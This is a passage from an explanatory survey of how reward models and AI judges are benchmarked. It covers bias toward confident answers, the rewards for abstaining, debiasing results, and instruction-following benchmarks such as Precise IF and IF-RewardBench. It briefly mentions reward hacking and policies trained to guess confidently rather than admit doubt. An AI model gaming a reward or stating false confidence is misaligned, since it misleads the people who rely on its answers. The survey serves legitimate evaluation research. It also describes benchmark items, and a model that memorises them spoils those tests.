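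A second experiment shows why that bias matters. Participants decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answer about a little-known capital city or look it up. They relied on confident answers nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements with no mark of confidence about as often. When the agent hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that removes hedges from doubtful answers therefore makes people less likely to check them.

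Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from the first RewardBench and added a line stating a confidence score from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models they tested consistently favored the confident copy, for rejected answers as well as chosen ones. The team also found that PPO training with an ordinary reward model generally improved accuracy but made the policy model's stated confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

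Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues replaced the numbers with words and compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four possibilities in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

This order allows a small penalty for unnecessary doubt, but the actual penalty was large enough to reverse the ranking of true and false answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. On MMLU, a set of academic questions, the Skywork model built on Llama scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one in about 54% of pairs. The same model scored 84.6 on the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2.

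The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the model could answer the question. This Skywork model preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those where it had ranked them incorrectly. But Malik and colleagues' model favored hedging in some cases, preferring hedged wrong answers to unhedged ones in 62.6% of pairs on a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options.

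Fein and colleagues cut the average penalty for hedging to almost nothing, using the same kind of correction as for length. All five models then usually scored the direct version higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and mostly scored the hedged version higher when they had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models contained some information about their own reliability, but the general penalty for hedging had hidden it.

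Leng and colleagues had tried to teach reward models the same distinction through training. They gave each chosen and each rejected answer a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy, and fine-tuned the reward model with this loss, where R is the score:

loss = log(1 + exp(R(chosen, low) − R(chosen, high))) + log(1 + exp(R(rejected, high) − R(rejected, low)))

The first term falls when confidence raises the score of a chosen answer, and the second falls when confidence lowers the score of a rejected one. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On school math, a Llama 3 8B policy model trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than one trained with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

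Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It scores the answer with the confidence statement removed, then adjusts the score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.4 to an answer's reward if the answer scores 0.5 above the running average, and subtracts 0.4 if it scores 0.5 below. The method uses the reward model's score in place of an answer key, so a false answer that the reward model overrates would get an extra reward for stating high confidence.

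### What "I don't know" earns

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Whether this pays during training depends on three scores. Let a be the average score of a correct answer, b that of a wrong one and c that of "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is pa + (1 − p)b. As long as correct answers score higher than wrong ones, guessing pays when

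p > (c − b) / (a − b)

Several recent projects set these scores by rule, using questions with known answers. *TIAR* (2026) analyzes a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the model should guess whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know" when the question has an answer, so any guess scores higher than abstaining. This is meant to stop the model from giving up on solvable problems. Abstaining earns a reward only when the question is unanswerable.

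Even when a reward favors the right behavior, a model may not learn it. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on school math problems received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Below a critical penalty, it kept answering, even on most of the problems where its earlier success rate was so low that abstaining had a higher expected reward. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

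A learned reward model has no such rule, so its score for "I don't know" depends on what annotators preferred. Fein and colleagues tested hedged answers, not abstentions, but their results suggest that abstentions would score low. If a correct answer with a hedge often loses to a confident wrong one, a hedge with no answer is unlikely to do better. The threshold would then be below zero, and a policy model trained on these scores would do best by always guessing.

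The main factual tests aren't designed to catch reward models that score a confident falsehood above "I don't know". An item that tests this would need "I don't know" as the chosen answer and confident falsehoods as the rejected ones. Preference Proxy Evaluations would count "I don't know" as wrong because it matches no answer key. RewardBench 2 had no separate label for abstentions, and its Factuality subset could contain such an item only if a model happened to abstain and both labelers approved.

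Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging supports the same conclusion. It greatly changed how the reward models treated uncertainty, but their average benchmark accuracy was 70.1% both before and after. The researchers call the benchmark RewardBench 2, although the 2,985 items they list match the size of the first RewardBench.

### Does debiasing make answers more truthful?

If formatting can outweigh facts, removing its influence should give facts more weight. Shinoda and colleagues tested this on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. They looked for neurons whose activity tracked five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When a model scored an answer, they replaced those neurons' activity with its median value. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

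They then used each reward model, with and without the change, to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They trained two policy models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reinforcement learning stage, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score reflects the probability a model assigns to the true options.

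| Policy model | Reward model | Original | Debiased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 58.50 | 59.50 | +1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 59.21 | 58.89 | −0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 62.78 | 63.06 | +0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 59.99 | 60.39 | +0.40 |

Three of the four scores went up, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that their method better reflects factual correctness. The scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the changes are small and the published scores have no error bars. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least three of the four scores would rise about 31% of the time.

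The gain with FsfairX is also hard to attribute to debiasing, because the method barely changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer answer (63.2% of cases before and 63.4% after). GRM's rate did fall, from 54.9% to 51.7%. That leaves two gains, of 1.00 and 0.28 points, as evidence for the idea.

Shinoda and colleagues also tested an older, stronger correction on RM-Bench, and the results show a limit of this approach. The method estimates how much of each score depends on length and subtracts that amount. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy ones, where the better answer has it. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference against them, without making FsfairX better at identifying correct content.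 The team didn't report TruthfulQA scores for this method, though they would have tested the link between format and truth more directly.

Other debiasing studies mainly use different measures of success. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the unwanted features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the training overcorrected a preference that already matched people's.

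Both of these methods also need a list of biases to start from. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose its own explanations of why one answer outscored another. The researchers tested each proposal by adding the supposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With their best explainer for FsfairX, only 48% of the proposals changed both scores in the expected direction, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. They used the explanations to build new training pairs, and report less reward hacking, where answers score well by exploiting flaws in the score.

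Fein and colleagues measured correctness directly by having each of their five reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to school math problems. Removing the length direction brought the correlation between score and length close to zero, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

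## How is a reward model tested on a single precise constraint?

The biases that make a reward model prefer a false answer to a true one can also make it prefer a well-written answer that ignores the instruction to one that follows it. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark that tests for this failure. Later benchmarks test only exact requirements, such as a word limit, because a short program can check which answer meets them.

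### Good answers to the wrong request

LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair does what the instruction asks. A hundred pairs come from existing preference data, filtered and edited until one answer was objectively better. The other 319 were built to mislead the model being tested.

Each of the 134 pairs in the largest misleading group starts with an instruction and a closely related one, found by searching the same dataset, that asks for something different. For example, the instruction might ask for three uses of vinegar in cleaning, and its neighbor for three uses in cooking. A weak model, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, answered the real instruction. The rejected answer was the dataset's reply to the neighboring instruction. It came from a stronger model or a person, so it is usually better written, but it is about cooking.

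GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction for another 92 pairs, and for 47 more it wrote a bad answer that looked good. The team made the last 46 by hand. They then showed every candidate pair to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs themselves. Two team members who hadn't built the pairs labeled a sample of 60 misleading ones and agreed on 57.

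The three preference-trained models that Zeng and colleagues tested chose correctly in 31% to 38% of the misleading pairs, where guessing would score about 50%. One of them, a reward model trained on labels from language models, chose correctly in only 17.9% of the neighboring-instruction pairs. To score that far below 50%, it must have been responding to something that consistently favored the wrong answer, most likely the better writing. But the team had kept only pairs on which ChatGPT had chosen the wrong answer, and any model with similar preferences will score below chance on those pairs. On the hundred ordinary pairs, the three models scored between 63.5% and 70%.

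GPT-4 did much better, scoring 73.1% on the misleading pairs with a plain prompt. Adding a few rules, including one to prioritize whether an answer carries out the instruction, raised this to 80.8%. With the same rules, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered the score to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning was often more biased toward the polished answer. GPT-4 scored 82.8% with their best prompt.

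The first RewardBench reused LLMBar's pairs in its Chat Hard section, and Malik and colleagues built the Focus domain of RewardBench 2 in a similar way. A language model rewrites the user's request slightly, and the rejected answers respond to the rewritten version. All 21 reward models in their main results table score above 80 on Focus, where chance is 25, and the best scores 98.4. The data differ from LLMBar's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but current reward models are clearly good at catching this kind of mistake. They have much more trouble rejecting answers that address the right request but miss one detail of it.

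### Letting a program decide

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a set of prompts with 25 types of constraint. For each type, a short Python function checks whether an answer passes or fails. Developers use IFEval to test policy models, but the same functions can label answers for a test of reward models.

Even a simple check can reject a correct answer. In one IFEval example, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A plain text comparison can confirm the ending, but it would fail an email that prints the sentence in bold, because the formatting marks count as characters. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks the answer without its first or last line and without some of the formatting marks.

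Frick and colleagues used IFEval prompts for the instruction-following part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They built the pairs as they did for their exam questions, but used IFEval's functions instead of the answer key.

In 2024 the scalar reward models scored between 54% and 64% on these pairs. The best was InternLM2-7B-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored one point higher than a model with 340 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 led on general knowledge and on mathematics, where it scored 86%, but it scored only 58% on these pairs with the same judging prompt. A baseline based only on length scored 52%.

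An IFEval prompt can carry up to three constraints, so an answer that fails may have missed one or all of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval, and attributes this to overfitting on the benchmark's small set of constraints. A reward model built on such a model may recognize those constraints without being any better at new ones.

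Pyatkin and colleagues compiled 58 new constraints, again with a checking function for each. They collected some from users of language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting, formatting and copying from the prompt. One constraint requires the response to contain two declarative sentences for every question.

### Building a Precise IF item

Malik and colleagues used these new constraints to build the Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) subset of RewardBench 2. For each prompt, they took an unreleased question from a real chatbot user and added one constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". They checked by hand that the constraint suited the question, since a rule about variable names makes sense only when the user wants code.

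Five models wrote the answers: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, and the versions of Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. The team chose strong models because weaker ones would seldom have satisfied the constraints. The team didn't tell the models to make mistakes, so the mistakes are natural. A verifier function checked each answer, and the team grouped one answer that passed with three that failed.

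The item about the root meaning of "politics" requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. One rejected answer has three sentences, with a row of emojis after only the last. A reader skimming it might well accept it because it ends in emojis, but the reward model has to notice that the first two sentences lack them. The verifier function checks the end of each sentence for an emoji and fails the answer at the first one missing.

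Checking the constraint with a program makes the labels in Precise IF more reliable than those in the Factuality subset, where two language models had to agree on which answer was accurate. A program can still split a sentence in the wrong place after an abbreviation, but misconceptions don't affect its results.

### Why one model writes all four answers

The four answers in a Precise IF item all come from the same model, whereas those in a Factuality item usually come from different models. Using one model makes the answers more likely to be similar in quality, which matters because the prompt asks for both a good response to the question and compliance with the constraint. If a poor answer includes the required emojis and an excellent one doesn't, it isn't obvious which is better, and labeling either one correct would be a matter of opinion.

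As a made-up example, suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that keeps the constraint, and scores GPT-4o's answers 1.0 higher than Llama's for general quality. If GPT-4o wrote the compliant answer and Llama wrote the others, the compliant answer wins by 1.5. If Llama wrote the compliant answer and GPT-4o wrote the others, the compliant answer loses by 0.5, although it received the same bonus. The item would then test whether 0.5 is a large enough bonus, and nobody knows how large it should be. When one model writes all four answers, the expected difference in quality is close to zero, so detecting which answer keeps the constraint should be enough to win. Using one model also removes any advantage from reward models' slight preference for text by the model they were built on.

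The control is imperfect because four answers by the same model still vary in quality by chance. The best of the three rejected answers will often be slightly better than the chosen one in other respects, so a reward model that gives only a very small bonus for compliance will fail some items even though it correctly identifies which answer meets the constraint.

Obeying a constraint can also make an answer worse. Malik and colleagues removed the most stringent word-level constraints, including one that requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, because they saw that the answers that complied were much worse. For the items they kept, they checked by hand that compliance hadn't lowered the quality of the chosen answer.

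This makes the labels fair, but it leaves out cases where following the constraint conflicts with answering well. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, although a usable recipe has to repeat words. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with verifier functions supplying the reward, its score on their new constraints rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggest adding the signal from a preference reward model to balance the two goals. Precise IF, by design, can't measure how a reward model would balance them.

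### What current reward models score

Malik and colleagues write in their introduction that leading models score below 40% on this subset, but in their results table 18 of the 21 models score above 40%, and the best scores 66.3%. The table is more reliable, since the sentence in the introduction is probably left over from an earlier draft with fewer or weaker models.

Yue and colleagues report scores from 2026, again with a plain prompt and with written guidance. They developed the guidance on 100 items of the subset, which left 60 for testing. The table's last column gives the 95% margin of sampling error, calculated from the score and the number of items.

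| Reward model | Type | Precise IF score | Items | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 66.3 | 160 | ±7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative judge | 61.9 | 160 | ±8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative judge | 54.4 | 160 | ±8 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 44.4 | 160 | ±8 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 41.9 | 160 | ±8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative judge | 41.9 | 160 | ±8 |
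| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with guidance | Generative judge | 76.1 | 60 | ±11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | Generative judge | 45.0 | 60 | ±13 |
| Qwen3-8B, with guidance | Generative judge | 42.8 | 60 | ±13 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | Generative judge | 30.0 | 60 | ±12 |

Yue and colleagues also report a score of 89.89 for a smaller judge, Rubric-ARM-8B, with guidance. This must be a misprint for about 58.89, because only that value fits the average they give for the same row.

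Precise IF is the lowest of the six domain scores for every one of the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' table. The median model scores 45.0 on it and 76.2 on Factuality. Since chance is 25, a score of 45 is worse than it looks. Suppose a reward model recognizes the compliant answer in a share d of the items and guesses among the four in the rest. Its score is then

score = d + (1 − d) / 4

Under these simple assumptions, the median model's score of 0.45 gives d ≈ 0.27, meaning it detects the compliant answer in about a quarter of the items. Skywork, the best scalar model, scores 0.663, which gives d ≈ 0.55, or just over half of the items.

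A larger base model doesn't help much with precise constraints. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same preference data, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored seven points higher than the smaller one on Factuality but 2.5 points lower on Precise IF. The pattern was the same with Tulu 3 as the base. A larger base model contains more factual knowledge, but identifying the compliant answer in the emoji item requires only knowing what an emoji and a sentence are.

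Guidance raised DeepSeek's score by 31 points, far more than the margin and about twice the gain on Factuality. Under the plain prompt, the task is to pick the best answer, and a model could reasonably choose a response with a slightly better explanation even if it lacks a required emoji. In the items used to produce the guidance, the better response is always the one that meets the constraint, so the guidance probably conveyed, in part, that the constraint takes priority.

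### How much 160 items can show

If a reward model's true success rate on items of this kind is p, the standard error of its score on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a score near 50% on 160 items,

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 points either way. The same score on the 475 Factuality items would have a margin of 4.5 points.

Skywork got 106 items correct and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99, a difference too small to settle which is better. Skywork's 24-point lead over Claude Opus 4 is well beyond chance. DeepSeek has the highest score in the table, 76.1, but that score is based on only 60 items, so its lead over Skywork's 66.3 could also be due to chance.

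The real uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the formula gives, because the formula treats the items as independent, but a reward model that can't handle a constraint will tend to fail all the items that use it. If Malik and colleagues had used all 58 constraints equally often, each would appear in fewer than three items, so the subset is too small to show which constraints a given model handles poorly.

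Precise IF and Factuality count equally in the overall RewardBench 2 score, but Precise IF has fewer items, only 160, so one more correct item adds 0.10 points in Precise IF and 0.035 in Factuality. Chance on the Precise IF items alone can move a model's overall score by about 1.3 points up or down. The models in third, fourth and fifth place overall have 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5, so a few Precise IF items could reorder them. Anyone choosing a reward model for its instruction-following should look at the Precise IF score itself, and preferably at a second test.

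### Two benchmarks called IFBench

That second test might be IFBench, a name two unrelated teams gave their benchmarks in 2025. The IFBench from Pyatkin and colleagues tests policy models on their 58 constraints, which Malik and colleagues also drew on for RewardBench 2. The IFBench that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling* tests reward models and judges.

| | IFBench by Pyatkin and colleagues | IFBench by Peng and colleagues |
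|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether a model can write an answer that satisfies the constraints | Whether a judge can pick the answer that satisfies them |
| Size | 300 prompts | 444 pairs of answers |
| Constraints | Up to two per prompt, all checkable by a program | Several per instruction, including style and content |
| Score | Share of constraints or prompts satisfied | Pairwise accuracy, where chance is 50% |

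A score of 50 would have beaten GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark in mid-2025, but random guessing would average 50 on Peng and colleagues' benchmark.

Peng and colleagues worked the constraints into the wording of the task and had GPT-4o answer each instruction eight times. They then paired an answer that met every constraint with one that didn't, so both answers in a pair come from the same model, as in Precise IF. They sorted the pairs by how many constraints the rejected answer breaks. The 264 pairs in which it breaks exactly one are the closest match to Precise IF, although their instructions also contain other constraints that both answers satisfy. Tests in which a judge assesses or ranks answers against many constraints, such as *IF-RewardBench* (2026), are harder.

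Six scalar reward models scored between 72% and 87% when the rejected answer broke three or more constraints, but only between 54% and 60% when it broke one. GPT-4o, judging answers it had written, got 54%. With 264 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the lowest of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing.

### Why counting and position are hard

Malik and colleagues publish a single score for Precise IF and don't break it down by type of constraint, so an explanation has to rest partly on how reward models work. A verifier function for the emoji constraint checks the answer sentence by sentence and fails it if even one emoji is missing. A scalar reward model processes the whole answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers and converts the state at the last token into a number, with no step for writing down that sentence four had no emoji or for counting again.

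Anything the model detects in sentence four has to reach that last state through attention, which combines information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. If one sentence in a twenty-sentence answer lacks its emoji, the other nineteen look exactly as they would in a compliant answer. A model can learn to give the exception a large weight, but nothing forces it to. Detecting that an answer is full of emojis is easier and nearly always leads to the right judgment.

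Word limits add another difficulty, because the score has to change sharply at a point set by the prompt. Answers of 199 and 201 words can be almost identical, yet under a limit of 200 one passes and the other fails. Under a limit of 300, both pass. The reward model therefore can't learn that any particular length is good, and has to count the words, find the limit in the prompt and compare the two numbers. This differs from checking facts, since a false claim about cricket is usually false whatever the user asked.

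Letters are also hard to check because language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words. The spelling inside a token isn't directly visible to the model, so to check an answer for the letter u, it must have learned which tokens contain that letter.

The training data probably matter as much as the architecture. People who compare two answers seldom count the words, so a two-word overrun rarely decides which answer they prefer. Pyatkin and colleagues' results for policy models suggest how much a better training signal can help. Before training with verifier functions, their Tulu model satisfied 7.0% of the constraints on words and 13.3% of those on sentences. Afterward, with the same architecture, it satisfied 48.1% and 36.7%. Writing differs from checking, since a model can keep track as it writes, but a gain this large makes it unlikely that architecture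 alone explains reward models' errors on such constraints.

A generative judge can count in writing, one sentence at a time, which may help a little. On the pairs with one broken constraint, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, scored 64.6% and 64.0%, compared with 59.8% for the best scalar model. These differences are within the margin of error.

Peng and colleagues got a much larger gain by having a language model write the check as code. Their system, RewardAgent, extracts from the instruction the constraints that a program can test, writes a Python script for each and runs it on the answer. If the script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. Each constraint scores 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not, and the system adds the average to the score of an ordinary scalar reward model.

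RewardAgent scored 78.0% on the pairs with one broken constraint when GPT-4o mini wrote the scripts. GPT-4o mini scored 51.9% when it judged the same pairs itself, and the scalar reward model alone scored 59.5%. Removing the code check lowered RewardAgent's accuracy across all 444 pairs from 75.5% to 60.4%. GPT-4o mini could evidently work out what the constraint required and how to test it, even though it could rarely tell from reading the answer whether the test would pass.

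## How are reward models tested on instructions with many constraints?

Real requests often combine several constraints, and a program can check only some of them. For example, a user may ask for a product description that has at most 100 words, uses a formal tone and mentions the warranty. A program can count the words but can't judge the tone. It also has trouble with a limit on part of an answer, such as ten titles of no more than eight words each, because it first has to identify which lines are titles.

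A team based mainly at Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu built *IF-RewardBench*, released in March 2026, to cover constraints like these. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 language models. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests. Another 202 come at the end of a conversation, where constraints from earlier messages may still apply. The remaining 247 come with a system prompt, whose rules take priority over the user's.

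### A label for every constraint

The team started with about 24,600 instructions from 14 public benchmarks, real chatbot use, and real requests to which a language model had added constraints. They filtered these for quality, complexity and variety. Each remaining instruction has a constraint checklist that came from the source benchmark or was written by a language model, and people corrected all of the checklists. For each instruction, one of the 16 models then wrote eight answers, so all the answers to an instruction come from the same model, as in Precise IF.

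For 218 of the instructions, the source benchmarks include programs that check the constraints. For the rest, two people independently judged whether each answer met each constraint, and a third reviewed all their disagreements and about a third of the other cases. The first two agreed 92% of the time, but three quarters of the constraints were satisfied, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67, which suggests that even careful readers can disagree about whether some constraints are met. Kappa rose to 0.87 when annotators later checked the settled labels.

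### When one answer counts as better

In one item, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation. The checklist splits "exactly one sentence" into two constraints, for a total of three. Answers A and D below follow the benchmark's example, and B and C are made-up intermediate cases.

| Answer | Double quotation marks | Fewer than two sentences | At least one sentence |
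|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence, double marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: two sentences, double marks | Yes | No | Yes |
| C: one sentence, single marks | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: two sentences, single marks | No | No | Yes |

The team records a preference for one answer over another only if the preferred answer does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, a condition called Pareto dominance. A therefore beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. The team records no preference between B and C, because B is better on quotation marks and C is better on length.

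Counting satisfied constraints would produce more preferences, but some would be debatable. Suppose one product description meets the word limit and mentions the warranty but has the wrong tone, while another meets only the tone requirement. The first would win the count two to one, but a customer who cares mostly about tone might choose the second, so the rule records no preference.

Yes-or-no labels also don't show how badly an answer breaks a constraint. If the limit is 100 words, answers of 105 and 300 words both fail, and the rule treats them as equal on length. Reviewers therefore removed pairs in which both answers broke the same constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less severely. They also removed pairs in which the supposedly worse answer was better written, or in which the two answers differed a lot in style. They kept 9,145 preference pairs (71.2%), almost 11 per instruction.

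Like Precise IF, the benchmark therefore can't measure how a judge weighs competing qualities. A judge could give far too much weight to formatting and far too little to tone without losing any points, as long as it ranked the dominant answer higher in each recorded pair.

### Judging a checklist and ranking whole answers

*IF-RewardBench* has two tasks. In checklist judging, the judge gets the instruction, one answer and the checklist, and decides whether the answer meets each constraint. The answer's score is the share of constraints that the judge marks as satisfied:

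score = (number of constraints marked as satisfied) / (number of constraints)

In overall ranking, the judge has to rank the answers as wholes, without a checklist. A scalar reward model scores each answer. A generative judge compares every possible pair, and the team turns the results into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players.

Ranking all the answers is a harder test than picking the best one, and it is closer to how several reinforcement learning methods use scores. These methods sample a group of answers to one prompt and reward each according to how its score compares with the others, so the order of the third- and fourth-best answers also matters.

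The team measured both tasks with the Kendall correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders every recorded pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it reverses every pair. When there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so

share in the right order = (1 + correlation) / 2

| Judge | Task | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
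|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Checklist | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Checklist | 0.639 | 0.570 | 0.619 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Checklist | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Overall ranking | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Checklist | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Overall ranking | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
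| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Overall ranking | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B | Overall ranking | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |

Gemini-3-Pro had the highest correlation of any model on checklist judging, 0.609, still well below the 0.755 that people reached. On overall ranking, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest correlation, 0.513, which corresponds to putting about 76% of pairs in the right order. The team didn't report overall ranking results for Gemini-3-Pro or people.

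Skywork's score of 0.133, the best of the eight dedicated reward models, corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. The same team ran Skywork on Precise IF, where its best-of-4 accuracy was 64.4%, so it must have ordered at least 64% of the pairs there correctly.

Part of the gap between Skywork and the generative judges exists because the comparison prompt told the judges to prioritize instruction-following, while Skywork, as a scalar reward model, can't take such an instruction. The team's filtering should have limited this disadvantage, since it removed pairs in which the worse answer was better written.

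### What a checklist adds

Every generative judge did better on average with a checklist, but Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without one on single requests. The checklist helped these two judges only on conversations and system prompts, where a judge has to work out which constraints apply before it can check them.

The Algiers item shows how this can go wrong. The user's message also asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks, the opposite of what the system prompt requires. Answer D follows the user and A follows the system prompt, so A is correct under the benchmark's rule. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6, another large language model, both chose D when they compared the two answers as wholes. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that following the user's latest and more specific instruction is usually better.

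Fifty of the 247 system-prompt instructions come from a benchmark in which the user's request often conflicts with the system prompt in this way. GLM-4.6's correlation on these was −0.568, so it reversed about 78% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474 and Skywork −0.489. A judge that couldn't tell which constraints an answer met would score around zero, so these models must have detected the difference and preferred the answers that the benchmark's rule ranks lower.

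These fifty instructions account for nearly all the difficulty with system prompts. If every instruction has equal weight in the average, DeepSeek's correlation on the other 197 must be about 0.38 and Skywork's about 0.17, both close to their results on single requests. The conflict never arises in checklist judging, because the people who corrected the checklist had already decided which instructions counted.

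A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested Claude models as judges of reports, some of which had left out a finding. Without a checklist, all three judges passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of those with a missing finding. With six handwritten checks, they caught every flaw and passed about 96% of the correct reports. Writing the same checks as a paragraph worked equally well, so the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for. A checklist written by a language model was far too strict, and judges using it passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports.

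*IF-RewardBench* supplies checklists that people have corrected, and a developer who has to generate them automatically can't count on the same results.

### Broken constraints are hard to detect

To measure how well judges verify single constraints, the team calculated one F1 score for violations and another for satisfied constraints. The F1 for violations combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge reports, and it is low if either share is low. The F1 for satisfied constraints is calculated the same way.

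Gemini-3-Pro's F1 was 0.91 for satisfied constraints and 0.68 for violations. Even careful human readers did worse on violations, scoring 0.92 and 0.74, and the model trailed them mostly on violations. Weaker judges scored much lower on violations, with an F1 of 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.34 for Qwen-3-32B.

Answers met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would get an F1 of roughly 0.85 for satisfied constraints. Qwen-3-32B's score of 0.853 is therefore almost no evidence of its ability, although its F1 for violations shows that it did catch some.

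Missed violations are especially harmful to a ranking. If the only difference between two answers is that one breaks the word limit, a judge that misses the violation gives them the same score and so cannot rank one above the other.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges' mistakes in research and coding tasks. In one, the checklist required certain fields in a table row. Qwen3.5-27B marked the item as satisfied because the row included a market, a study period and a conclusion, but overlooked the required fields. Judges also wrongly reject answers. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a filter for public code because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard, which the checklist hadn't asked for.

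### Which constraints are hardest to judge

*IF-RewardBench* sorts constraints into seven categories and compares judges on each, using a measure that adjusts for how often answers satisfy the constraints. Judges did best on numbers and formats, and worst on style (such as writing in the manner of magical realism) and situation (such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War). The gap between judges and people was also widest on style and situation. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit these categories.

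This comparison covers only general language models doing checklist judging. The checklist specifies which number to check, and many of these models can count in writing before they answer. This may explain why they get good results on numbers, while reward models have trouble with counting in Precise IF.

Judges also did better when all the constraints applied together than when they formed a chain or a choice. A chain sets out tasks in order, such as giving the year of a painting, then its background and then its influence. A choice depends on a condition, such as describing the painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. A judge that is wrong about whether the painting shows an animal will check for the wrong language, no matter how well it recognizes either one.

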